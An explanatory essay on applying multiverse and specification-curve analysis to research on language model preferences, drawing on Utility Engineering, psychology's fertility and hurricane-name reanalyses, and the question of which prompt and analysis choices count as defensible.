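# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of language model preference findings

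## Language model preference findings and the decisions behind them

Researchers ask large language models about matters of taste and value, such as which of two jokes is funnier, which name is nicer, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. When the answers lean one way, the researchers report a preference finding, a claim that a model favours one option, value or group over another, usually with an estimate of how strongly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use "preference" as shorthand for a model behaving as if its choices came from a preference ordering, and they claim nothing about the mechanism inside the model.

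To measure a language model's preference, researchers have to word a question, offer some answers, configure the program that generates the reply, convert the replies into numbers and combine the numbers. Most of these decisions can be made in more than one sensible way, and a different choice can change the finding. A specification is one complete set of these decisions, from the wording to the final statistic. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats a study under every specification that a competent researcher could defend.

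*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because its procedure is explicit and later researchers have disputed it. The team, most of it at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and collected choices between them from 23 models. The paper's main claim was that larger models choose so consistently that their choices amount to a value system. The same procedure produced the claim that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, values lives in some countries above lives in others.

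### Collecting the answers

Each prompt contains two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, and the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". This forced choice gives the model no permitted way to express indifference. The obvious alternative is to add a neutral option, such as "no preference".

The question could also have been worded differently. Mazeika and colleagues tried variants such as "Which of these choices would you select?" on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and reported that the resulting rankings correlated highly. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had a model paraphrase one seed question until they had 50 versions, and asked about every pair under all 50. They point out that a paraphrase can introduce a bias. "Which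 item would you select first?" might favour whichever item comes earlier in the alphabet, an effect there is no reason to expect with "prefer". Chawla and colleagues dropped "prefer" altogether and asked which joke is funnier. That is a reasonable question, but it changes the target quantity (what a study sets out to estimate), because people often prefer a joke that isn't the funnier one.

Researchers also have to choose which pairs to ask about. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. By default, Mazeika and colleagues query about 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes, which here is roughly 9,000, or 7% of the total. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a rough utility scale. They then query new pairs whose outcomes are close together on that scale and have had few comparisons so far, refit the scale, and repeat. Chawla and colleagues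 had only 50 items per dataset, so they were able to ask about every pair.

Another decision is how to generate the model's answers. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every candidate token at each position. The temperature setting controls how the program picks from those probabilities. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely candidate, and at temperature 1 it draws candidates in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the letter for outcome X a probability of 70% and the letter for outcome Y 30%, whichever order they come in. Twenty answers at temperature 1 will contain about fourteen Xs, while twenty at temperature 0 will all be X. Net preference, the share of answers choosing X minus the share choosing Y, is therefore about 0.4 at temperature 1 and 1 at temperature 0 for the same model and question.

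Mazeika and colleagues used temperature 1 and collected ten answers with the outcomes in one order and ten with the order swapped. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, used temperature 0 in its consistency check. It repeated each comparison ten times and set the pass mark at 95% agreement, which allowed for some variation even at temperature 0. Mazeika and colleagues report that, in the two GPT-4o models, average utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This is reassuring about the ranking of outcomes but less so about the size of the gaps between them, because a utility scale with every gap doubled would still correlate perfectly with the original.

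### Turning answers into a finding

A program has to turn the model's text replies into votes, a step called parsing. This is trivial if every reply is a bare "A" or "B", but Chawla and colleagues note that models frequently refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. Suppose that out of twenty replies, nine choose X, three choose Y and eight refuse. A competent researcher could defend either of two ways to handle the refusals. If they are discarded, X wins 75% of the time, a net preference of 0.5. If each counts as half a vote for each side, X wins 65% of the time, a net preference of 0.3.

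Next, researchers combine the votes from the two orders into one choice rate. Some models pick "A" whichever outcome is listed there, and averaging the two orders turns that habit into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way of expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it reliably takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also show that averaging makes the utility scale predict unseen choices better. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a simple bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Such a bias would decide close choices but not override strong preferences, and averaging would cancel it too. A researcher who sees the habit as bias could reasonably exclude these pairs instead of scoring them as ties.

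Choice rates for thousands of pairs are hard to take in, so the next step compresses them into one number per outcome. A pairwise utility model does this. The version in *Utility Engineering*, which goes by the name Thurstonian, treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a centre μ and a spread σ. To predict a choice between x and y, imagine drawing one value from each curve; the higher draw wins. What counts is the distance between the centres relative to the combined spread:

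$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted rate at which x beats y is Φ(z), where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x's centre is 1 above y's and each variance σ² is 0.5, x should win 84% of the time. Fitting adjusts the centres and spreads until the predicted rates match the observed ones as closely as possible.

A common alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a single score θ and predicts that x wins with probability $e^{\theta_x}/(e^{\theta_x}+e^{\theta_y})$. Both formulas assume that a language model has a single scale of preference, and this assumption matters much more than the choice between them. Chawla and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B, when asked whom to sacrifice, picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No single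 ordering can produce this cycle, so they propose a mixture of several internally consistent orderings, with each answer drawn from one of them. Their formal test assumes that every item has the same kind of noise, so part of it does not apply to a Thurstonian model with a separate spread for each outcome. However, no choice of spreads can produce a genuine cycle. Mazeika and colleagues reported cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for their largest models, but Chawla and colleagues mostly tested much smaller models, so both results may be right.

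The headline claim about coherence also rests on held-out accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues hold back some pairs, predict the winner of each from the fitted utilities, and report how often the predictions are correct. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. They also report average confidence, the typical share of answers going to the favoured side, which was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser. The random chooser's confidence is above 50% because the sample is small. In twenty tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent face comes up 58.8% of the time on average. This is sampling noise, the variation that remains when nothing about the specification changes. The accuracy figure also depends on the decision to reduce each choice rate to a winner, which treats a 55% lean and a 99% lean alike. Scoring the predicted probabilities would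 be the natural alternative.

Claims about how much of one good a model would trade for another depend on further analysis decisions. Mazeika and colleagues ask about different quantities N of each good, fit the curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, and find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Because the curve is logarithmic, modest gaps in utility turn into large ratios. With a = 1 for both goods, a gap of 2.3 in b means an exchange rate of ten to one. With a = 0.5 for both, the same gap means about a hundred to one. They drop any good whose fitting error exceeds a fixed threshold. Another curve or threshold would also be defensible, as would reporting only the choice rates and no exchange rate.

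### Two kinds of decision

Wording, answer options, order, labels, temperature and number of repeats are elicitation decisions. They alter what the model receives or how it generates, so researchers must collect new answers to test a change to any of them. Parsing, exclusions, the choice of utility model and the final statistic are analysis decisions, which researchers can change using the answers they already have.

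The practical difference is the amount of computation required. Nine thousand pairs with twenty answers each come to 180,000 answers for one model under one specification. Crossing four wordings with two temperatures raises the total to more than 1.4 million, whereas trying a second parser on saved text takes almost no computation. Researchers are therefore tempted to vary only the decisions that need little computation.

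Elicitation and analysis are not completely separate. In *Utility Engineering*, the fitted utilities determine which pairs the program queries next, so a different utility model would have led to different data. Elicitation can also rule out some analyses. If the prompt demands a single letter, no parser can later recover the hedge that the model might otherwise have written.

### Why one honest analysis is still exposed

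Psychologists described this problem before anyone surveyed language models. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, and which conditions to compare. They reviewed about 30 articles for their treatment of reaction times and found that "too slow" could mean the slowest 2.5% of responses, those over one second, or those over five seconds. None of these rules is necessarily incorrect, so a researcher can justify any of them.

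They then simulated data with no real effect. A test at the usual threshold should give a false positive in 5% of such samples. A researcher free to choose between two outcome measures, add ten observations per condition, control for gender and drop one of three conditions could find at least one significant result in 60.7% of them. To illustrate the problem, they also ran an experiment with 20 students. Those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a control tune (p = .040).

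Simmons and colleagues added that none of this requires bad intent, but their account still suggests a researcher who tries several analyses and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a single analysis is enough to cause the problem. They distinguished a researcher who fixes the test in advance, one who runs many tests and reports the best result, and one who runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They believe the last case is common. In their invented example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, and so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever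 pattern appears, once and in good faith, but the reported p-value doesn't account for the tests they would have run if the data had shown another pattern.

The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions and a third of the replies are refusals. She adds "respond with only A or B" to the prompt and runs the study again. If refusals had been rare, she would have kept the first prompt and discarded them. She reports one reasonable analysis, but her choice of that analysis depended on the data.

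Writing everything down in advance would solve that problem, but a decision fixed beforehand can still be arbitrary, and the finding can still depend on it. This second problem is arguably worse for language models, and more data will not solve it either. Gelman and Loken remark that multiplicity matters little when real differences and samples are large and measurement error is small, and large samples are easy to collect from language models. But twenty thousand answers to one wording only reduce the sampling noise, giving a very precise estimate of what the model does under that wording. One of the guidelines Simmons and colleagues proposed for reviewers was to require authors to demonstrate that their results do not hinge on arbitrary analytic decisions, and authors cannot do that with a single specification.

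### A model's own preferences and simulated people

Adding "You are Joe Biden" before the forced-choice question, with everything else unchanged, changes the study's target quantity to what Biden would choose. Mazeika and colleagues did this for more than 30 political figures and party averages, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as ordinary citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data. Researchers call a set of such answers, generated to stand in for human respondents, a silicon sample.

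Simulating survey respondents involves all the decisions described above and a few more, such as how much of each person's profile to include, but the results can be compared with data from real people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined part of a highly cited silicon-sample study by Argyle and colleagues (2023), which tested whether simulated respondents reproduce the associations between survey answers found in humans. The correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from .23 to .84, depending on the configuration. That range is alarming, but researchers can at least use the human data to see which configurations did badly. They can't use it to pick one best configuration for every purpose, because settings that did well on one feature of the data generally had no advantage on another.

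When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match their simulated citizens, its agreement with the simulation's majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This result doesn't show whether actual citizens would have voted the same way.

A model's own preferences have no answer key. If one wording gives a net preference of 0.4 and another gives −0.1, no survey of humans can settle which is closer to the truth. Researchers can partly make up for this by running the same procedure on questions with known answers, and Chawla and colleagues included city populations and the half-lives of isotopes among their tasks. Failure on these questions would be evidence against the procedure, but a procedure that ranks cities correctly could still rank jokes incorrectly. Beyond that, researchers can only compare specifications with one another.

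## How psychology reruns an analysis under many specifications

In the mid-2010s, psychologists developed systematic ways to compare specifications. The two best known are multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. Several of the people who had described researcher degrees of freedom helped invent them.

### The fertility surveys

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, which Gelman co-wrote. They reanalysed two surveys by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) on whether women's religious and political views vary with the menstrual cycle. The first survey had 275 participants and the second had 502. In both, Durante and colleagues reported that single women in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious than other single women, while among women in committed relationships the difference ran the other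 way. The p-values were .012 and .004. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually call anything below .05 significant.)

Durante and colleagues estimated each woman's fertility from the start dates of her last two periods. They used these dates to calculate her cycle length, predicted her next period, and counted back to find her current day in the cycle. They treated days 7–14 as high fertility and days 17–25 as low, and excluded women on any other day. They also had to classify each woman as single or committed. One of the four answers on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", could mean either, and they classified the women who chose it as single.

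Steegen et al. picked out five decisions in this procedure and listed reasonable options for each, taking them where possible from other papers by Durante and her collaborators:

- Which days count as high and low fertility. There were five options, and Durante had used every one of them in print.
- How to predict the next period: from the calculated cycle length, from the length the woman herself reported, or (in the second survey only) from the date on which she expected it.
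- What to do with the ambiguous relationship answer: count it as single, count it as committed, or drop the women who gave it.
- Whether to keep every woman or only those with cycles of 25–35 days, going by either the calculated or the reported length.
- Whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates.

For the second survey, this gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. Sixty are inconsistent because they use a woman's calculated cycle length in one step and her reported length in another, which leaves 210. The first survey leaves 120 because it had no question about when the next period was due. Steegen et al. built a data set for every remaining combination and ran the original statistical test on each.

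| Outcome | Original p-value | Share of analyses with p < .05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | .012 | 6% (7 of 120) |
| Religiosity, second survey | .004 | 42% (88 of 210) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | .001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | .004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | .002 | 57% |

In the first survey, the p-values for religiosity ranged almost evenly from 0 to 1, and Steegen et al. concluded that the effect was too fragile to take seriously. For four of the other outcomes, roughly half the analyses were significant, and Steegen et al. recommended reserving judgment unless someone can give a good reason to prefer some options over others.

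Counting significant results is a crude summary, though. Dropping participants tends to raise the p-value even if the effect stays the same size, so some of these analyses may have missed the significance threshold only because they included fewer women. Steegen et al. used p-values because Durante and colleagues had, and note that a multiverse of effect sizes would be just as legitimate.

To see which decisions were responsible, Steegen et al. also drew a grid with one cell per combination and shaded the cells with p-values below .05. For social attitudes, the finding depended on how the ambiguous relationship answer was classified. The result was significant in nearly every cell when women who gave that answer were counted as single, and in none when they were counted as committed. Steegen et al. suggest rewording the answer in future surveys to remove this decision, which would cut the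 two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations. They found no such pattern for voting and donation preferences, where any of the five decisions seemed able to change whether the result was significant.

### Listing specifications for the hurricane study

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They described it in a 2015 working paper, *Specification Curve*, and later published it as *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). The researcher lists the reasonable specifications, plots the estimate from each in order of size, and tests whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect.

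A specification has to fit the theory, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another one to be included in the list. For example, taking the logarithm of x + 1 and of x + 1.1 would count as one option. Without the last rule, a researcher could pad the list with near copies of a specification that gives the result they favour.

Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a claim by Jung and colleagues (2014) that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because such names sound less threatening and people take fewer precautions. The journal later published four critical letters, which proposed specifications in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues listed the disputed decisions and others that nobody had raised.

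| Decision | Jung and colleagues | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which storms to include | All but the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey | Keep one or both; also drop up to three of the most damaging |
| How to measure femininity | Ratings from 1 to 11 | Male or female |
| Which regression model to use | Negative binomial, a model for counts | Ordinary linear regression on the logarithm of deaths |
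| What the theory predicts | A larger effect in storms that do more damage | The same effect in every storm; an effect that depends on wind speed or category |
| What to adjust for | Damage in dollars and air pressure | The logarithm of damage; the year |

Simonsohn and colleagues give reasons for each alternative. They included the logarithm of damage because a few storms did far more damage than the rest. They allowed the same effect in every storm because Jung and colleagues had stated their hypothesis that way, and because about 90% of the hurricanes killed at least one person. They considered it sensible to add tropical storms, which also have gendered names and would have more than doubled the sample. They left them out because they wanted a typical demonstration, and most studies cannot expand their data so easily.

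The full crossing came to 1,728 specifications.

### Reading the two panels

A specification curve has two panels. In the top panel, each dot is the estimate from one specification. For the hurricanes, the height of the dot is the number of additional deaths associated with a feminine name. The lower panel has a row for every option in the table, and the marks directly below each dot show which options produced that estimate.

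The dots are sorted from the smallest estimate on the left to the largest on the right, so the curve always rises, and the rise does not indicate a trend. The informative features are how high the dots go, where they cross zero, and how many are significant. Simonsohn and colleagues got estimates from about −1 to +12 additional deaths. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, the direction Jung and colleagues had predicted, but only 37 were significant.

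The lower panel helps explain the differences. In a full crossing, every option of a decision appears equally often. If the decision makes no difference, the marks in its rows are spread evenly from left to right. If the marks for one option cluster at the left, that option tends to produce low estimates. In the hurricane plot, the dots below zero mostly sit above the marks for ordinary regression, the logarithm of damage and no adjustment for year. Someone who wanted to report that masculine names are deadlier could have found about twenty specifications to support it, but the plot shows clearly that they all rely on an unusual combination of options.

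The marks in a row can also cluster at both ends. In an alternative version of the plot, Simonsohn and colleagues showed how the share of specifications that did not adjust for year changed from the lowest estimates to the highest. The share was about 50% among the lowest estimates, fell to about 20% around the middle, and rose again among the highest. Leaving out the year makes the estimates more extreme in both directions. A researcher who compared only the average estimates with and without the adjustment could easily miss this, because the high and low estimates would partly cancel out.

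The 2015 figure plots only 300 of the specifications: the 50 with the lowest estimates, the 50 with the highest, and 200 drawn at random from the rest. The 100 extreme results make up a third of the plot but only about 6% of the multiverse, so anyone who judges the spread by eye will overestimate it.

All the specifications reuse the same storms, so a coincidence in the data will push most of the estimates in the same direction. For this reason, even 1,704 positive estimates out of 1,728 don't by themselves show that feminine names probably have an effect. The joint test allows for this by shuffling the names among the hurricanes and comparing the original curve with the curves from the shuffled data. The original data produced 37 significant results, and 425 of 500 shuffled data sets produced at least as many.

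The curve also made some of the debate over the hurricane paper unnecessary. Jung et al. and their critics disagreed about how to handle damage and which storms to drop. Simonsohn et al. found that even accepting Jung et al.'s choices on both, changing almost any other arbitrary decision makes the effect nonsignificant.

For comparison, they reanalysed a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who had applied for real jobs with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and the gap was significant in 85. The median gap was 3.1 percentage points. A second finding, that a better résumé helped Black applicants less, had the predicted sign in 79 specifications but was significant in only 13.

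I would not read the 90 out of 90 as 90 separate hurdles, however.

The 90 specifications combine two regression models, three samples (men, women and both) and fifteen measures of résumé quality. The choice of quality measure has little bearing on whether Black names get fewer callbacks, and Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that the set suits the second finding better. A curve with many specifications can look reassuring just because it varies decisions that were unlikely to matter.

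### Why a few robustness checks are not enough

Researchers in economics and political science have long reported several specifications side by side in the columns of a table. But they choose the columns themselves, usually after seeing the results. Checks that change one decision at a time also miss problems that appear only when several decisions change together.

For example, there are ten consistent ways to change a single decision in Durante and colleagues' specification for religiosity in the second fertility survey. Nine of them still give a p-value below .05, according to the grid that Steegen et al. published. An author who picked three of the ten at random would have a 70% chance of seeing no failures, and would then probably call the finding robust. Yet it is significant in only 42% of the full multiverse, because most of the failures involve two or more changes at once.

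Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis differ much less. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from the open-research teaching project FORRT, mentions that other researchers have distinguished them by the type of plot (a histogram and grid, or a sorted curve) and by the use of a statistical test on the whole set of results. The original demonstrations also differed in scope. Steegen et al. varied the data processing and kept the statistical test fixed, while Simonsohn and colleagues varied both. But Steegen et al. said that researchers could combine every data-processing choice with every choice of test, and researchers can also sort the estimates from a multiverse analysis into a curve. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "multiverse analysis" for the whole family of methods, which makes a specification curve one way to plot a multiverse.

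### Giving the same data to many teams

Another way to find out how much a result depends on the analyst is to run a many-analyst study, in which independent teams get the same data and the same question and each team decides how to answer it. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 of those teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same question about immigration policy, and their estimates also varied substantially.

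These studies show which specifications researchers actually choose, whereas a multiverse may include combinations that nobody would choose. The studies are less useful for finding out why teams disagree. Two teams may differ in their exclusions, covariates and regression model all at once, and 29 teams cannot cover every combination. A full crossing pairs each option with every consistent combination of the others, which makes the option's effect much easier to isolate.

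A multiverse contains only the options its designers thought of. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a compromise in which a group of researchers contributes to the list of possible decisions before anyone runs the analyses.

Many-analyst studies can also take months or years to coordinate. Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and collected almost 5,000 analyses of three data sets, and the conclusions again varied widely. In a study of model preferences, however, language models are the participants rather than the analysts, which raises the problem of decisions researchers make before they have any data to analyse.

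### Decisions that change the data

Reanalysis cannot change which questions a survey asked. Steegen et al. could reclassify the women who chose the ambiguous relationship answer, but they couldn't find out what those women would have said to a clearer question. They also couldn't use the expected date of the next period in the first survey, because Durante and colleagues hadn't asked for it.

*The Multiverse of Methods* (Harder, 2020) extended the method to decisions about data collection. Its multiverse consists of real data sets from studies that collected their data in different ways, whereas a classic multiverse consists of many processed versions of one data set. For the fertility question, researchers might compare surveys that word the relationship question differently, or compare a survey that estimates fertility from dates with one that tests for the surge in luteinizing hormone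 around ovulation.

This is the closest precedent for a multiverse analysis of language model preferences, because most decisions in such a study are about how to elicit the preferences. Reanalysing one set of saved replies, even in a thousand ways, would not show how the model responds to another wording.

Harder's version of the multiverse collects new data for each specification, so sampling noise makes the results differ somewhat even if the method makes no difference. The classic multiverse mostly avoids this problem because it reuses the same data. Steegen et al., for example, drew every analysis from the same pool of women. Suppose a model's true net preference is 0.2 and a researcher collects 20 independent forced-choice answers. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.96/20), or about 0.22, and the standard error of the gap between two such runs is about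 0.31. Two runs of the same prompt could easily differ by 0.3, so a gap of that size between two wordings would be unremarkable. With 1,000 answers per wording, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.04, and a gap of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the wording matters.

### The cost of asking again

A data-collection multiverse with human participants quickly becomes expensive. Four decisions with two options each make 16 versions of a questionnaire. At 500 participants per version, roughly the size of Durante and colleagues' second survey, a researcher would have to recruit and pay 8,000 people. Giving all 16 versions to the same 500 people would be cheaper, but they would get bored, remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Some questions can't be studied this way on any budget, because researchers can't, for example, rerun the last sixty years of hurricanes with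 different names.

A language model can answer all 16 versions without these problems. If the program starts a new conversation for each prompt, and no memory feature carries text over, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so neither order nor fatigue affects its replies. The researcher doesn't need to recruit participants, and a program can collect 8,000 one-letter replies in parallel. If a critic proposes a seventeenth version, the researcher can run that too, as long as the same model is still available.

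However, 8,000 replies from one model only give a more precise picture of that model, while answers from 8,000 people show how people in general vary. A claim about language models in general requires more models.

Larger studies also require a lot of computation. Linde and colleagues note that language models usually require special hardware or paid access, and that a multiverse multiplies the cost. A finding about one pair of options needs few answers per specification, but a utility scale for hundreds of outcomes, as in *Utility Engineering*, needs far more. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample of specifications if the full set is too large. Linde and colleagues prefer to focus on the most important decisions. They add that researchers should preregister their selection, since judging which decisions are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom.

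## Which specifications count as defensible

A multiverse should contain every defensible specification, so someone has to decide which ones qualify. The psychologists who invented the method gave only brief guidance on this. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) offers a fuller test. Two options belong in the same multiverse only if there is no reason, before anyone sees the results, to expect one to work better or to answer a different question.

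They sort decisions into three classes:

- **Equivalent (Type E).** The options measure the same thing about equally well, so the choice is arbitrary. They belong in one multiverse.
- **Non-equivalent (Type N).** Theory or evidence shows that one option is worse, or that it estimates something else. Researchers should drop a worse option and analyse a different question separately.
- **Uncertain (Type U).** Nobody can say whether the options are equivalent, or they probably aren't but nobody knows which is better. Researchers should run each option separately and treat the comparison as exploratory.

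Two options may not be equivalent because one is a poorer measure. Orben and Przybylski (2019), for example, studied teenagers' well-being with more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items, many of them very short. One of the full questionnaires had 25 items and a reliability (the share of variation that is signal rather than noise) of about .80. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from it has a reliability of only about .14, so the short versions were bound to make any effect look weaker. Even if all of the item's signal reflects well-being, a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .07 with the single item and .18 with the full questionnaire.

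Options can also estimate different effects. If inflammation causes depression partly by causing pain, adjusting for pain gives the direct effect and leaving it out gives the total effect. Finally, some options give less precise estimates, usually because they exclude more data. In one study of generosity that Del Giudice and Gangestad cite, different exclusion rules left between 114 and 300 participants.

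*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) uses "defensible" more loosely, to mean any specification that could pass peer review on its own. By that standard, a psychologist could score a memory test by the percentage of correct answers or by a formula that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both scores are common in published work, but they measure different things. The looser standard suits a study of why published results disagree, but a claim about one target quantity needs the stricter standard.

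### Two ways to get the list wrong

Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated a study of 300 people to show what happens when a multiverse includes non-equivalent options. They set the true direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20 standard deviations. Four biological markers measured inflammation, three with moderate accuracy and one poorly. They then combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of adjustment variables and four rules for outliers, without asking whether each was justified. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01 and only 27% were significant, so most readers would conclude that the effect was fragile or absent.

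Half of the specifications adjusted for fatigue, which caused much of the trouble. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to have more depression, because something else must explain their tiredness. Adjusting for fatigue therefore lowers the estimate and can hide a real effect.

When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the options they could justify, two combined measures and three outlier rules remained. All six specifications gave significant estimates, between 0.14 and 0.16. (These are below 0.20 because the markers are imperfect.)

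But suppose the researchers didn't know whether fatigue was a result of depression or one of its causes. If it was a cause, adjusting for it would be correct. Del Giudice and Gangestad ran the same six specifications with that adjustment and got estimates from −0.04 to 0.01, none significant. The simulated data cannot show which account is right, because both predict the same pattern of relationships. A researcher who published only one set of six could confidently report that the effect was perfectly robust or that it was absent, depending on the set.

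Leaving out an awkward option is harder to detect than including a bad one, because a specification curve has no row for an option nobody tried. Suppose a model favours one outcome by 0.4 whenever it has to choose, but shows no preference when it can decline. If a multiverse uses 500 wordings and none of them lets the model decline, the preference will appear in all 500.

Researchers therefore need grounds for exclusion that don't depend on the estimate. Del Giudice and Gangestad doubted their fourth marker because it barely correlated with the other three, without considering its correlation with depression. Similarly, a researcher could drop a wording because the model fails under it on questions with known answers, such as which of two cities is larger, but not because it gives an unusual preference. Short and colleagues describe tests that treat specifications as equivalent if their results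 on some criterion fall within a set margin. If that criterion is the preference estimate itself, the test will remove the disagreement that the multiverse should reveal.

Short and colleagues also report an objection that no two procedures are strictly equivalent, since any difference in processing changes the data. This is a fair point about language models, where changing one word can shift the probabilities of everything that follows. But a multiverse only requires specifications that measure the same quantity about equally well, even if their results differ.

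### Sorting the decisions in a preference study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would rather a town built a library or a park. The target quantity is the model's net preference for the library. If the researcher changes the question and someone could answer the two versions differently without contradicting themselves, the versions are probably about different things.

**Swapped option labels** are equivalent because the letters carry no information about the options. The library can be "Option A" and the park "Option B", or the reverse. A habit of answering "A" would distort the two versions by the same amount in opposite directions, so a researcher who wants the best estimate should average them to cancel it, but one studying how far a published result depended on its labels should keep them separate.

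Whether a paraphrase is equivalent to the original question depends on its wording. "Which would you prefer?" and "Which would you rather have?" are equivalent, because it would be incoherent to prefer a park but rather have a library. "Which should the town build?" is not equivalent to either, because someone could prefer a park and still think the town needs a library more. Many paraphrases fall in between, so someone has to read them to judge whether they are equivalent.

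A translated question may not be a defensible specification, even if the translation is good. Bilingual readers can check whether the Japanese question means the same as the English one, but not whether the model has one preference that it expresses in both languages or a separate tendency in each. If the claim is about how the model answers in English, the Japanese version is outside its scope. If the claim is about the model in general, the researcher should plot a curve for each language and compare them.

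Temperature 0 and temperature 1 are non-equivalent if the target is the size of the net preference, because temperature 0 turns even a slight lean into a unanimous result. If the target is only which option the model is more likely to choose, both settings measure it, but with different precision. At temperature 0, one single-letter answer is enough. At temperature 1, a majority of 20 answers will favour the library 95% of the time if the model has a 70% chance of choosing it, but only 59% of the time if that chance is 55%.

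**Reasoning on versus reasoning off** is probably the hardest case. Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This arguably doesn't change the target, since a person who thinks before answering is still reporting a preference. But the final answer then depends on the written reasoning, which may introduce considerations that the question left out, such as the cost of books. I don't think either argument is decisive, so this decision is uncertain unless the claim specifies a mode.

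**An assigned role** usually makes a specification non-equivalent, because instructions such as "You are Joe Biden" or "You are a librarian" elicit someone else's choice. "You are a helpful assistant" is a stock phrase that hardly describes a character, but it might still shift the answers, so a cautious researcher would treat it as uncertain.

**An added neutral option** is non-equivalent if the claim concerns the size of a preference. Suppose a model's forced choices split 60–40 in favour of the library over the park, a net preference of 0.2. If 80% of its answers move to "no preference" when that option is added, and the rest split as before, the library gets 12% and the park 8%, a net preference of 0.04. The first number measures the model's lean when it has to choose, and the second its lean when it can decline. For a claim about direction alone, the decision is uncertain, because the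 answers that move may come mostly from one side.

Most of these classifications depend on how the researcher words the claim. "The model prefers libraries" doesn't specify the language, the reasoning mode or whether the model can be indifferent, so its multiverse is much larger than that of "the model picks the library when it must answer in English without reasoning".

### There is no complete list of prompts

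Even with a clear target, nobody can list every acceptable prompt, because a one-sentence question can be reworded indefinitely. A survey answer such as "dating or involved with only one partner", by contrast, can be classified in about three ways. A critic could therefore argue that every multiverse of prompts is incomplete and that its results depend on which prompts the researcher happened to include.

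There are countless possible prompts, but this problem isn't specific to prompts. Linde and colleagues point out that there are also countless ways to draw a random sample from a data set, so every multiverse is a selection from a possibly infinite set. Researchers can handle prompts as pollsters handle people, by defining a population, sampling from it and limiting their claims to it.

For example, the population might be all the one-sentence English questions that a particular program writes when told to paraphrase a seed question, minus those that independent readers reject as changing its meaning. Suppose a researcher draws 50 at random, collects enough answers to measure each one precisely, and finds that the model favours the library on all 50. If the model failed to favour it on a share *q* of the population, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% once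 *q* exceeds about 0.058. So the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the model fails to favour the library on fewer than 6% of such prompts, even if the population is infinite.

This doesn't cover prompts outside the population, including longer conversations and questions that real users ask. Critics can still dispute the choice of population, but at least they can see it and propose another.

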